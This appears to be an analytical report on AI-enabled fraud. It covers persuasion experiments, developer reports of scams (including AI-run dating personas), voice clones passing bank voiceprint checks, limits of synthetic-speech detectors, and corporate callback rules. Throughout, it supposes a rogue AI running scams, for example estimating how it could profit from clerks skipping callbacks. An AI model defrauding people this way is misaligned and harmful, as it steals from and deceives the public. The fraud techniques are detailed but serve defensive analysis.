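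Participants in the opinion experiments could also hardly tell when their partner was saying false things, which is more worrying for fraud. Whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of their partner's claims that were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

About four and a half months after the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants a new £1 and found no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers. This fading would hardly affect a fraud that needs one payment the same day, though it could matter more in a con that lasts for weeks. The researchers also note that persuasive skill does not give an AI access to people, because platforms increasingly check who is using them.

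### What AI developers have found in real scams

Experiments show what AI can do under arranged conditions, but AI companies can sometimes see how criminals use it in practice, because some scammers use their models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the groups it had banned, including a scam network apparently based in Cambodia, were mostly adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it.

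The next reports show more automation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes operation "Date Bait", a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. Social media adverts led targets to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent them to Telegram, where human workers and automated messages continued the conversation. Then a human "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write and translate, pressed them for increasingly large payments by bank transfer or digital wallet.

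A person took over from the AI at about the same point as in the Myanmar compounds. The scammers' messages suggested they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify either figure.

A second case in that report, "False Witness", is closer to impersonation fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers and the FBI's complaint centre, and offered to recover money for people who had already been defrauded. They used ChatGPT mainly to translate messages to and from their targets, so people were still holding the conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a network near the Cambodian border town of Poipet that ran romance, investment, gambling and fake-police scams. Workers there also ran the scams themselves, using AI for personas, translation and forged documents.

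An Associated Press investigation suggests how much AI can add to one worker's output. For *Four days to make victims fall in love*, Kinetz (2026) interviewed Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who was trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar and posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. He said he typically chatted with more than 100 people at once, using software built on American AI models. Records he smuggled out indicate that he targeted some 50,000 people in a month.

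The worker cannot have courted all 50,000 people, and many of them probably never answered. But if the records are accurate, he contacted around 1,700 people a day. A person was still at the keyboard, and supervisors carrying electric batons patrolled the desks, but he reached more people than the term "human-paced" suggests.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most automated case. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human and filled them with personas run by Claude, Anthropic's model. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. Users bought in-app coins to keep matching and messaging.

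No human wrote the personas' messages. The studio mixed in gig workers, about one for every three AI personas, to do what Claude could not, such as live video calls and following users back on social media. This helped convince users that the apps were genuine. Some users may well have paid without ever talking to a person. This still differs from the fraud that callbacks and holds are meant to stop. The studio sold conversation under false pretences, and its personas were strangers, not people the users already trusted. It also collected small payments inside an app, so nobody had to be talked into a bank transfer.

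As of December 2026, no public report documents a scam that AI ran without people from first contact to the receipt of money. The reports are incomplete, because AI developers see only how their own models are used and publish the cases they find most notable. A gang running an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in their logs.

Developers may also miss scams that do use their models. Gressel and colleagues put 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations through three moderation tools, and none of the tools correctly identified any of them. The individual messages were only friendly. One tool flagged 98% of a comparable set of fake tax demands, which suggests that threatening impersonations are easier to detect than friendly ones.

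### How much automation the argument needs

A gang can become much harder to discourage by automating only part of its work. If AI took over all the contacting and befriending in the Myanmar division, and the other 13% of the staff carried on as before, each scam would take about an eighth of the labour it takes now.

In the earlier invented example, a gang spent £2,000 of labour on each attempt and gave up when a check cut its average income to £1,400. If its labour cost fell in the same proportion, to £260, it would still make £1,140 per attempt and have no reason to stop. This calculation is rough, since senior staff cost more than trafficked workers and CEO fraud divides the work differently. Senior staff would also limit the number of attempts, because they can pressure only so many victims at once. Still, the calculation suggests that a check that works mainly by wasting a gang's time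 could lose much of its effect even while people still run the scam.

A rogue AI without accomplices would have to extract and receive the money itself, and those are the stages with the least evidence of automation. It could try to hire people, as the dating-app studio did, but any of them could expose it.

The clearest evidence would be an operation that handled more victims than its staff could have handled by hand. Message counts alone are not enough to show this. One person sending a message every 30 seconds for 12 hours a day would write about 20,000 in two weeks, so around 120 people could have typed all 2.36 million messages on the dating apps. The Myanmar division had about 260 people doing that sort of work. Anthropic does not say how many gig workers the studio used, but there would have been roughly 1,500 if the ratio of one real person to three personas held across the whole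 network.

Investigators would therefore need a staff list, message logs and payment records from the same operation, to show which victims paid without any staff joining the conversation. Police who raid a compound could collect all of these. A controlled test could also help if participants stood to lose money they cared about and had a real chance to check the story, though an ethics board might not allow it.

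Recruitment would be an easier sign to watch. If AI were replacing the people who message victims, compounds should stop hiring them while fraud losses stay high. The Poipet network was still hiring, and OpenAI found that the network's members had used ChatGPT to make job adverts for "chatters" that offered flights, accommodation and visas.

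## Voice authentication after voice cloning

Software that could run a whole scam by itself would still have to get past the bank's checks. Banks use voice authentication to stop criminals from getting into an account by phoning and posing as its holder. AI threatens this check most directly, because a caller passes it by sounding like the customer.

### How a voiceprint check works

To enrol, a customer proves their identity some other way and then lets the bank record their voice. Lloyds Bank, whose *Voice ID* page still advertised the service in November 2026, asks for at least three clear recordings of the phrase "My voice is my password". Software turns the recordings into a voiceprint, a set of numbers that describes more than 100 features of the voice. Some systems need no set phrase. Ulster Bank's *Voice ID* recognises enrolled customers from ordinary conversation with staff.

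When someone later calls claiming to be that customer, the software measures the caller's voice in the same way and calculates a similarity score. The caller passes if the score reaches a threshold, which the bank can usually adjust. Companies using Amazon's product could set it anywhere from 0 to 100, according to AWS's technical reference page *AuthenticationConfiguration*.

No one sounds exactly the same twice. Colds, background noise and poor phone lines all lower the score, so a bank that sets the threshold very high will turn away some of its own customers (false rejection), while one that sets it too low will let strangers in (false acceptance). MoneySavingExpert (2016) reported that some customers of the phone and online bank First Direct had complained of "horrific" problems with its new voice check. Anyone who failed it twice in a call had to answer questions instead, such as how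 much they had spent on a recent transaction.

An invented example shows why cloning upsets this balance. Suppose that genuine customers score 0.70 on average, strangers speaking in their own voices score 0.10, and clones of customers score 0.68. Scores vary from call to call in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for customers and clones and 0.10 for strangers. If the bank received 1,000 calls of each kind, it would see roughly these results:

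| Threshold | Customers rejected | Strangers accepted | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 23 | 1,000 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.60 | 23 | 0 | 945 |
| 0.70 | 500 | 0 | 345 |
| 0.80 | 977 | 0 | 8 |

A threshold of 0.50 separates strangers from customers almost perfectly, because their scores are far apart. Clones' scores overlap with customers' scores, so a threshold of 0.70 would lock out half the bank's customers and still admit a third of the clones. If clones scored exactly like customers, every threshold would accept the same share of both, and the score would not help the bank tell them apart.

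This is also why a very low published error rate can mislead. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for federal agencies, require any biometric system to accept no more than one impostor in 10,000. But the test for that rate uses "zero-effort" impostors, who make no attempt to imitate anyone, and NIST warns that the rate does not account for active impersonation.

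### Clones against the software

Journalists showed in early 2023 that cloned voices could pass voice authentication. Joseph Cox of Vice used a free online service to clone his voice from five minutes of recorded speech, then used the clone to get past the voice check at Lloyds. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* reports that he could then see his balances and recent transactions. A month later, Guardian Australia reported that a journalist had done much the same at Centrelink, Australia's welfare payments agency. Both journalists broke into their own accounts and already knew the other details a caller has to give, so their tests don't show how often a clone would succeed.

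*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often cloned voices pass speaker verification. The researchers, from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Chinese online bank WeBank, used 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers to train three open-source cloning programs. They tested the clones on speaker verification software with its threshold set so that only 0.01% of ordinary impostors would pass. The clones passed 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the time, depending on the program.

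Genuine recordings of the same speaker typically score between 0.6 and 0.8 in systems like this one. The three groups of clones averaged 0.56, 0.60 and 0.68. Slightly fewer than half of the 0.56 group passed and slightly more than half of the 0.60 group did, so the threshold was probably just under 0.6, at the bottom of the genuine range. Raising it much would therefore have rejected genuine customers, as in the invented example.

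The abstract's claim that cloning can "easily bypass commercial speaker verification systems" goes further than the experiment supports. Hong and colleagues tested one model that they had trained themselves, not a bank's live service. A bank may also check the number a call comes from, or check for signs of synthetic speech. The 20 minutes of clean recordings is also far more than the three to ten seconds in U.S. Bank's advice. Many ordinary customers, unlike podcasters and executives, do not have that much speech online.

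Still, the weakest of the three programs got through more than four times in ten. NIST allows up to five failed biometric attempts in a row before a system must impose a delay. A clone with a 43% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in five tries 94% of the time if the attempts were independent, but they are not, and a poor copy of one voice would probably keep failing. An attacker with cheap labour could more simply move on to the next customer. A gang needs staff to collect recordings and make the calls, while a rogue AI could do both itself, though it would still need each customer's account details.

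### Detectors for synthetic speech

Banks' suppliers have responded with anti-spoofing detectors, which estimate whether the sound came from a person. The bank can then refuse a caller whose voice matches the customer's but which the detector flags as artificial. Amazon's product, for example, gave a spoofing risk score alongside the match score.

Developers train a detector on many recordings of real and synthetic speech, and it learns which features distinguish them. These are often small flaws left by the program that generated the speech, such as unnatural jumps in the sound wave. A new cloning program may leave different flaws or fewer of them, which would make the detector less likely to catch its speech.

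Hong and colleagues compared detectors by equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to miss fakes and wrongly flag real recordings at the same rate. Their best detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on clones from the three programs it had trained on, but 24.84% on speech from eight other systems, where it got about one recording in four wrong.

The second test had only 326 recordings, and most of the synthetic ones came from closed systems or ones available only as demonstrations. Developers usually publish their best demonstrations, so the test may have been harder than an average attack. A change of language does not seem to explain much of the fall, because the same detector had error rates of only 3.5% to 4.6% on two large English collections. Those collections were from 2021, though, so their fakes were older.

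A detector with a 25% error rate would be unusable in a call centre. According to ABA Banking Journal (2026), the American Bankers Association's magazine, banks flagged one call in 750 as potentially fraudulent. Suppose the same share of callers were fraudsters using synthetic voices, so that ten calls in 7,500 were fraudulent. With an error rate of 0.83%, the detector would catch nearly all ten and wrongly flag about 62 customers, which staff could handle. With an error rate of 24.84%, it would catch seven or eight and wrongly flag about 1,860. A bank could make the detector less sensitive so that it flagged fewer real customers, but more fakes would then get through.

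Some failures are easier to fix. Background noise raised the detector's error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, and training it on noisy recordings brought this down to 2.55%. Suppliers can also retrain detectors on new cloning programs once they have samples. But Hong and colleagues think that new kinds of speech generator appear monthly, while retraining takes months or years. If so, detectors would always lag behind the newest generators, and an attacker with access to an unreleased program would have a long time to use it before suppliers could retrain their detectors to catch it.

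### Human listeners

Bank staff may not notice an AI voice that the software misses. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested 22 Americans on 16 short clips of scam calls, such as a warning about a compromised bank account. Commercial AI voices read the scripts in half the clips, and two men read the same scripts in the other half. The participants labelled 37.5% of the clips correctly.

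Bhatti and colleagues describe this as worse than guessing, but participants could also answer "uncertain", which the researchers counted as wrong, so a person picking blindly among the three answers would be right a third of the time. A better measure corrects for the participants' general tendency to answer "human", and by that measure they had almost no ability to tell the two kinds of voice apart. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for about five of the eight human ones. Many people treated "um", pauses and audible breaths as proof of a human speaker, but the researchers had put hesitations into the scripts that both kinds of voice read.

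Training did not obviously help. The 41% who had taken part in a security awareness programme got 9.6 clips out of 16 wrong on average, about the same as everyone else. The sample is tiny, and there were only two voices of each kind. Each clip lasted 10 to 15 seconds, and listeners might notice more in a long conversation. The voices were also generic, so the study did not test whether a clone could pass as someone the listener knew, which is harder.

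Phone staff would be in a similar position to the participants, except that they usually don't know the customer's voice. They can still notice an odd request.

### Who has withdrawn voice authentication

NIST's guidelines of July 2025, the strongest official statement against voice authentication, state that biometric comparison based on voice "SHALL NOT be used", with no exceptions. Face and fingerprint checks are still allowed, but only together with a physical device that the person holds. NIST limits biometrics in general because they aren't secret and others can often obtain them without consent. It also requires a central computer to confirm that a sample comes from a trusted sensor before comparing it. This is a problem for voice checks over the phone, because a bank doesn't control the caller's microphone. The guidelines bind federal agencies but not banks.

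Three large suppliers of voice authentication have left the market or are withdrawing from it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) closed Connect Voice ID to new customers on 20 May 2025 and ended support on 20 May 2026. Google removed references to its Speaker ID product from its website in July 2025, according to Mitchell (2025), in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*. Microsoft planned to retire Azure's speaker recognition service on 30 September 2025, according to Bedhiafi (2025), a volunteer moderator on the company's help site. Microsoft also owns Nuance, which once dominated voice authentication for call centres. Nuance's main product was still in use in 2025, but a consultant, Matt Smallman, told Mitchell that Microsoft had not officially sold it since July 2024.

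Amazon's and Google's departures from voice authentication were not simply a response to voice cloning. AWS told customers only that it had decided to end the service "after careful consideration". Simon Marchand, a fraud consultant quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, blamed poor investment and a lack of expertise. Smallman thought that Amazon and Google had sold cheap products without the synthetic speech detection that the biggest banks wanted, and that the growing risk of an embarrassing break-in with a cloned voice made it easier to leave. AWS advised its customers to switch to Pindrop, another voice authentication company, and let them take their stored voiceprints along, so a bank that followed the advice would have kept using voice authentication.

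The organisations that use voice authentication have moved much less than the suppliers. At least twelve describe it as a current service or appear in recent documents as using it:

- In Britain, Lloyds, HSBC, Santander and Ulster Bank advertise it. Halifax was also running it in November 2025, when it refused to enrol a customer who later complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service.
- In the United States, PLANADVISER's *Businesses Want Cybersecurity to Protect Voice Recordings, per Survey* lists the financial firms TIAA, Transamerica, Fidelity, Schwab and Empower.
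- In Australia, Centrelink and the Australian Taxation Office use it. The tax office accepts voices in its app as well as by phone.

Some of these web pages are undated and may be out of date. Other institutions were adding voice authentication well after the 2023 tests. Bank of Ireland announced in May 2024 that a €34 million upgrade of its phone and customer record systems would include it, and Metro Credit Union in Massachusetts signed up in 2025.

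Both organisations that journalists embarrassed in 2023 still offer voice authentication. Lloyds tells customers that only they can get into their account information by voice, but the same page advises people who use a speech synthesiser not to enrol, because some of these machines share a voice. Fidelity tells its customers that a voiceprint "cannot be duplicated or used elsewhere". That may well be true of the stored file, but someone with a clone of the customer's voice doesn't need the file.

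### Altman's warning and the banks' reply

At a Federal Reserve conference in Washington on 22 July 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said it terrified him that some financial institutions apparently still accepted a voiceprint as authentication, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*. He said AI had "fully defeated" the method and predicted a fraud crisis. In 2024, while preparing its own voice cloning tool, OpenAI had advised businesses to phase out voice-based authentication.

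In American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, Jim Mortensen, an adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, agreed that voice checks could be fooled and recommended combining voice with a PIN or a security question. Adam Gill of Stearns Bank argued for adding layers of security rather than giving up biometrics altogether. Neither Gill nor the other banker in the article, from Bankwell, said that their bank used voice authentication, so these replies support biometrics in general more than voiceprints. TIAA, which has used voice authentication since 2016, defended it more directly, telling PLANADVISER that it had kept improving the technology and that trained staff also monitor calls for unusual activity.

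How much protection a voice check adds to other checks depends on what the attacker already has. Without a voice check, a criminal who knows a customer's PIN would succeed on every attempt. With one, between 43% and 83% of first attempts would succeed, based on the pass rates that Hong and colleagues measured. The reduction would be far larger against criminals without cloning tools, and it would hinder a human-paced attacker more than an AI.

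Extra security checks help only if an attacker has to pass all of them. At First Direct in 2016, customers who failed the voice check could answer security questions instead, and the same is true at Lloyds today. The account is therefore only as safe as the easier check. The recent transactions that Cox accessed are also the sort of thing First Direct's questions asked about.

A bank might sensibly keep voice authentication mainly because security questions, such as a mother's maiden name, are a weak replacement. Criminals can buy or guess the answers, or coax them out of customers. Mitchell writes that scammers who use synthetic speech to trick customers endanger such credentials far more than they endanger biometrics. A bank that dropped voice authentication and went back to security questions alone could end up with more fraud.

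### What replaces a voiceprint

Banks that want to drop voice have three main alternatives, and they differ in how they would stand up to a persuasive machine.

With app confirmation, the bank sends a request to the customer's phone during the call, and the customer approves it. Cloning the customer's voice doesn't help a caller pass this check. But the customer might approve a request they didn't start, particularly if a second caller posing as the bank tells them to. One-time codes have a similar weakness. NIST does not class any code typed in by hand as resistant to phishing, because a fake website can pass the code straight on to the real one.

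Passkeys remove that weakness for online logins. A passkey is a secret cryptographic key that stays on the customer's phone or computer, or in an account that syncs between their devices. At login, the device uses the key to answer a challenge from the bank's website. The key works only with the web address it was created for, so it fails on a fake site even if the customer is fooled. Customers also cannot read a passkey out over the phone. But some companies support passkeys without requiring them, so an attacker can still use the older login methods. In a letter of August 2026 published by the Senate Finance Committee, US senators named seven brokerages that did this, including Vanguard, Robinhood and Morgan Stanley Wealth Management.

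A phone call has no web address, so a bank would have to ask the caller to log in to its app before staff discussed the account. Customers who have lost their phones can't do that, and will call to ask for another way in. If the bank lets them back in after they give a few personal details, an impersonator who has those details could get in the same way.

The third option is to make people come in person. In March 2025 the US Social Security Administration, which pays state pensions and disability benefits, announced that people who could not prove their identity through its website would have to visit an office to change their bank details or start a claim. It soon relaxed the plan for claims made by phone. The agency was tightening phone requests in general, so this is not an example of withdrawing voiceprints, but it shows how requiring visits burdens people who are old, disabled or far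 from an office.

Of the three, an office visit would probably hinder a rogue AI most, because the AI would have to find a person willing to go. A passkey would also be a serious obstacle unless the AI had broken into the customer's device. App confirmation depends on the customer's judgement, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results on persuasion are not encouraging. All three protect the customer's login, but none stops a customer who has been deceived into making the payment themselves.

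### What would settle the question

NIST's prohibition came 29 months after Cox's Lloyds test, Amazon's product closed after 39 months, and Lloyds was still enrolling customers after 45. In early 2023 the hardening view would have predicted a faster response, with banks soon refusing to accept voices as proof as the adaptation buffer ran out. Cloning tools were already on general sale when Cox made his test, so there was hardly any buffer left.

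That is slow, but it would be reckless only if the check is now letting thieves in, and the public evidence on this is poor. HSBC UK announced in 2021 that Voice ID had stopped almost £249 million of attempted telephone fraud in a year, with attempts down 50%. A figure like that could justify keeping the system, but this one dates from before cloning was cheap and counts only the fraud the bank caught. ABA Banking Journal reports that voice fraud in banking rose by about 30% in 2025, and its leading example is a finance worker who sent $25 million after a call in the chief financial officer's cloned voice. No voiceprint software was involved in that case, so a figure for "voice fraud" that includes such cases cannot show whether voice authentication is failing.

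A useful comparison would need telephone banking losses per thousand calls, split by whether the caller got through by voice alone, voice with a second factor, security questions or the app. Banks presumably hold these records. If losses through voice rose after 2023 while losses through the other routes did not, the case for withdrawing voice authentication would be nearly complete. The date each bank withdrew it would also help show whether losses then moved to security questions, which Lloyds and HSBC need to know.

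## Callback rules and company payment procedures

When somebody phones a bank, the bank has to judge a voice on a line that the caller chose. In a callback, the person about to pay instead calls a number already on file. The payments clerk at the furniture importer would call the managing director's number, so a fraudster would need control of that phone or its number as well as a copy of the director's voice.

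Criminals sometimes intercept callbacks. They can persuade a mobile network to move a number to a new SIM card, put spyware on the handset, or trick someone into changing the company's staff directory before the call. Faking caller ID is much easier, but it works only on incoming calls. When the clerk dials out, the network connects the call to the number's real subscriber.

Replying to a text message is a weaker check than calling back, even when the message comes from a familiar number. The Association for Financial Professionals, an American body for corporate treasury staff, surveyed 465 of them in January 2026. Among organisations that reported fraud on company mobiles, 36% had received texts from a known number whose phone a criminal had compromised (AFP, 2026).

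### The procedure step by step

Companies word their rules differently, but one that protected the importer would need roughly these steps:

1. The clerk ends the call, however genuine it seems. Staying on the line to be "transferred" to the director would leave the fraudster in control of the channel.
2. The clerk takes the director's number from the staff directory, or a supplier's number from the signed contract. A number in the email, on the new invoice or from the caller doesn't count.
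3. The clerk asks what payment the director wants, and to whom. A busy person may say yes to a summary that somebody else reads out.
4. If nobody answers, the payment waits. Otherwise a fraudster could simply choose an afternoon when the director is on a plane.
5. The clerk writes down the number dialled, the time and the answer, and a second person checks this record before releasing the money.

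One of AFP's respondents described a case in which staff got the second step wrong. Someone posing as a client emailed new bank details, and the accounts team phoned the number in the email to confirm them. By chance, the company's system recorded the new details incorrectly, so the payment went to the real client. The fraudster complained, and the company sent a wire transfer, which came back because the fraudster's account could not receive wires. Nobody spoke to the real client until after the wire came back.

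Requiring a second approver, as in step five, is a common rule. PNC, an American bank, recommends dual approval for significant payments. This works well against a dishonest clerk or a thief who has stolen one person's login, but less well against deception. In another AFP case, a scammer took over a supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which the company processed with all the usual approvals.

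The same scammer also got the supplier's bank details changed in the company's system before the treasury team could confirm them. A change of bank details needs its own callback, because every later payment to that supplier will go to the new account without any further deception. The email requesting the change may look legitimate, since a fraudster inside the supplier's mailbox can write from the genuine address and quote genuine invoices.

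Some companies also agree a code word, or a question that only the real person could answer. This tests what the caller knows, but over a channel the caller may have chosen. It is useful when the clerk can't reach the director any other way, but it depends on the answer staying secret. A fraudster could ring the director, pretend to be the clerk and ask for the word. An email thief who reads years of someone's messages, like the one McKenzie described, might already know the answer.

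All these rules depend on the right people controlling the company's accounts and phone numbers, but an IT help desk can mistakenly give an attacker control of an account. The attacker calls the help desk, pretends to be an employee who is locked out, and asks for a new password and for login codes to go to a new phone. If this works for a director's account, the attacker can send payment requests from it. Clorox, the cleaning products company, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that agents at its IT contractor, Cognizant, had reset passwords for a hacker without checking who was calling. Cognizant denied responsibility for the breach that followed.

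A help desk can also call the employee back on the number in the personnel records. This fails when the employee really has lost their phone, which is a common reason to call. The help desk then has to ring the employee's manager or ask the employee to come to the office.

### How American law divides the loss

American commercial law gives banks a reason to offer callbacks to their business customers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, covers most business bank transfers. Under its default rule, if a thief sends a payment order in a company's name, the bank must refund the company.

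The bank can shift the loss to the company if the two had agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was "commercially reasonable", and the bank followed it in good faith. Even then, the company can recover the money if it proves that the thief did not get access or useful information from the company's people or systems, which is difficult.

Whether a procedure was commercially reasonable is for a judge to decide. The judge considers the size and frequency of the company's usual payments, what it told the bank it wanted, which alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. Two appeal court rulings show how this works:

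- In 2012 a federal appeals court found that the bank of Patco, a construction company in Maine, had not used a reasonable procedure. The bank's software had rated a series of thefts as very high risk, but nobody at the bank acted on the scores.
- In 2014 another federal appeals court left Choice Escrow, a Missouri property settlement company, with a $440,000 loss. Hackers had sent the money using one employee's login, and the company had declined the bank's offer to require a second employee's approval.

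The statute names callbacks as an example of a security procedure, so a bank that offers them is in a good position in a dispute, and a customer that refuses them in writing may be taking on the risk. The 2022 revision, which each state must adopt separately, adds that requiring orders to come from a known email address or phone number is not by itself a security procedure. Because the test also depends on what similar banks do, the standard should rise as callbacks spread, which modestly supports the hardening view.

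However, all of this concerns orders that a thief sends. If a fraudster deceives the clerk into sending the payment, the order is the company's own, and the company has no right to a refund under Article 4A. If the bank rang the company to confirm, it would probably reach somebody who believed the payment was genuine. The company therefore has a stronger reason than its bank to check with the supposed requester.

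Article 4A also lets the receiving bank credit a payment by account number alone, even if the name doesn't match, unless the bank knows about the mismatch. An American company therefore can't count on the name check that British banks run, and has to phone the supplier to confirm the account instead.

Nacha, which writes the rules for America's main system for batch bank transfers, introduced fraud monitoring duties in two phases, the second starting in June 2026. The duties apply to both banks and the companies that send payments, and they target business email compromise, among other frauds. *AI Fraud Outpaces Human Defenses*, a January 2026 survey by Trustpair, which sells fraud prevention software, found that 45% of American companies didn't know the rules were coming.

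### The Fideuram theft

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest bank. In February 2026, its chairman at the time, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. This account comes from Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relied on two people familiar with the matter.

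The story was plausible. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) explains that the fake Messina said technical problems prevented Intesa from acting directly. The sum was normal for a deal of this kind, and Fideuram managed about €450 billion.

A phone call followed from someone who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm, a lawyer Molesini knew personally. Reuters' sources said the callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Emails that seemed to come from the law firm then supplied the account details, and Molesini told the finance department to make the transfers.

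*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) adds details from a Milan court's seizure decree. The WhatsApp message came from a different number than the one Molesini had for Messina, but the familiar tone and references persuaded him. The false lawyer had him sign a confidentiality agreement and sent eleven payment instructions on the firm's headed paper. Meanwhile, someone posing as the company's chief executive messaged Fideuram's head of finance on WhatsApp, telling him to expect a request from Molesini for urgent and confidential transfers. When the request came, it seemed to confirm that message.

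The first transfer, of €4.98 million, went to a Portuguese company on 23 February, the same day as the first message. Six more went to other Portuguese companies the next day, and on 25 February four payments totalling €42.565 million went to Hong Kong. Banco BPI, a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money, warned Fideuram that day that the transactions looked suspicious. Reuters' sources said Fideuram had quickly detected irregularities. Both accounts may be true, since Williams describes internal checks after the warning.

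The published sums disagree:

| Account | Sent | Recovered or frozen | Missing | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | €95m | about €53m | some €36m | about €6m |
| il Giornale | €95m | €59m | €36m | none |
| Williams, from the decree | €95.18m | €55.67m | about €39.5m | none |

Reuters' figures leave about €6 million of the total unexplained. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) gives figures that add up, but its two listed recoveries, more than €40 million in China and €13 million in Portugal, come to nearer €53 million than €59 million. The decree's figures are the most precise, and La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* also puts the loss at €39.5 million. If these figures are right, all the Hong Kong money came back, and everything still missing had gone to Portugal in the first two days. Investigators believe the missing money was converted into cryptocurrency.

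Molesini received the call that convinced him. The request involved an unfamiliar number, a secret deal and an urgent deadline, and the fraudsters had supplied everyone who confirmed the story. According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), the real lawyer knew nothing about it. Calling either of the men being impersonated on a number Molesini already had would probably have ended the fraud.

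The reports do not specify what callback rule Fideuram had, which limits what can be learned from the case. If no rule covered the chairman's instructions, adding one could close that gap. If staff set a rule aside because the chairman was asking, the problem is harder to fix. Reuters reported that neither Molesini nor any other Fideuram executive was under investigation. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons.

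The Fideuram theft became public only in September, too late for two other banks to learn from it. Milan prosecutors are investigating two more bank frauds that used cloned voices, il Giornale reports. In one, a manager authorised transfers of about €24 million in May, three months after the Fideuram theft. The other involved a smaller bank and about €2 million. Prosecutors had not linked the three cases.

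### The question that stopped the Ferrari call

The attempt on Ferrari in July 2024, which Bloomberg reported at the time, began in a similar way. An executive received WhatsApp messages from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, on an unfamiliar number. The sender described a big acquisition and said that a lawyer would send a confidentiality agreement. Then a caller, with a good imitation of Vigna's voice and southern Italian accent, discussed a confidential deal that needed a currency hedge.

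The executive noticed slight mechanical intonations and said he needed to identify the caller. When he asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

This worked because the executive was suspicious and thought of a question the caller could not answer, but companies can't rely on either. Software will probably stop producing the mechanical intonations, and if Vigna had recommended the book by email, an attacker with access to his mailbox might have known the title. Suspicion can also fade. In the 2024 theft of about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup, a faked video conference reassured a worker who had doubted the first message. Under a callback rule, the employee doesn't need to be suspicious or think of a question, because they have to make the call even when nothing seems wrong.

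One success and one failure aren't enough to show how often either happens. Companies have little reason to publicise the frauds they fell for, and those that stop an attempt may never mention it.

### How many companies call back

AFP asked companies which measures they had against business email compromise, and how well they thought each one worked:

| Measure | Companies using it | Users who call it "very effective" |
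|---|---|---|
| Policy for verifying changes to invoices, bank details and contact details | 96% | 58% |
| Calling a known contact at the payee, using a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
| Senior sign-off above a set amount | 94% | 52% |
| Ban on starting payments from an email or similar message | 91% | 53% |
| Passcode known only to the two parties to a transfer | 42% | 52% |

Respondents rated callbacks highest, and none called them ineffective. But these ratings are the opinions of the people who run the controls, most of whom have probably never seen a cloned voice defeat one. Only 7% of the organisations that experienced payment fraud in 2025 reported a deepfake attempt.

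The sample also leans towards large companies with professional treasury teams. About 59% of respondents worked for organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, and only 7% for organisations with less than $50 million. The furniture importer would probably be in the second group. In Trustpair's survey, 13% of companies had no process for checking suppliers' bank accounts.

Nearly every company in the AFP survey has a callback rule, yet 74% of companies were targets of business email compromise in 2025, and losses continue. The survey measures adoption, and a figure for how often staff skip the call is hard to find. AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* reports that several incidents involved teams bypassing callback procedures. It also describes a company that made three payments totalling $150,000 after what seemed a routine request from a trusted supplier, and recovered $915.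 These cases all come from companies that were defrauded, so they show that staff sometimes skip the call, but not how often they skip it across all the requests they handle.

### An attacker who can keep trying

If staff always follow the callback rule, an AI gains little from speed, because a thousand calls in cloned voices would lead to a thousand callbacks to real directors. A failed voice check at a bank may not alert anyone, but each callback alerts the director to the impersonation, which makes another attempt at the same company harder.

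Staff make exceptions to callback rules, particularly when a request seems to come from a superior. AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026) describes someone who received an urgent payment request that appeared to come from their boss, and who could easily check it because the boss was sitting next to them. A junior clerk would find it much harder to tell an impatient director, apparently abroad, that the payment must wait for a phone call. A clerk who annoys the real director this way may not insist on a call again.

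The earlier invented example shows how much the exceptions would matter. Each attempt costs the gang £2,000 and the AI £20, and a successful theft brings in £28,000. Suppose an attempt succeeds whenever the clerk skips the callback and fails otherwise. The gang then breaks even if clerks skip the callback in one attempt out of 14, while the AI breaks even if they skip it in one out of 1,400.

If clerks skip the callback 1% of the time, a company would probably think its rule was working well. The gang would lose an average of £1,720 per attempt and give up, while the AI would make £260. An AI that tried 10,000 companies once each could expect about 100 payments, worth £2.8 million in total. It would not need to pressure any one clerk repeatedly, and no company would see a pattern.

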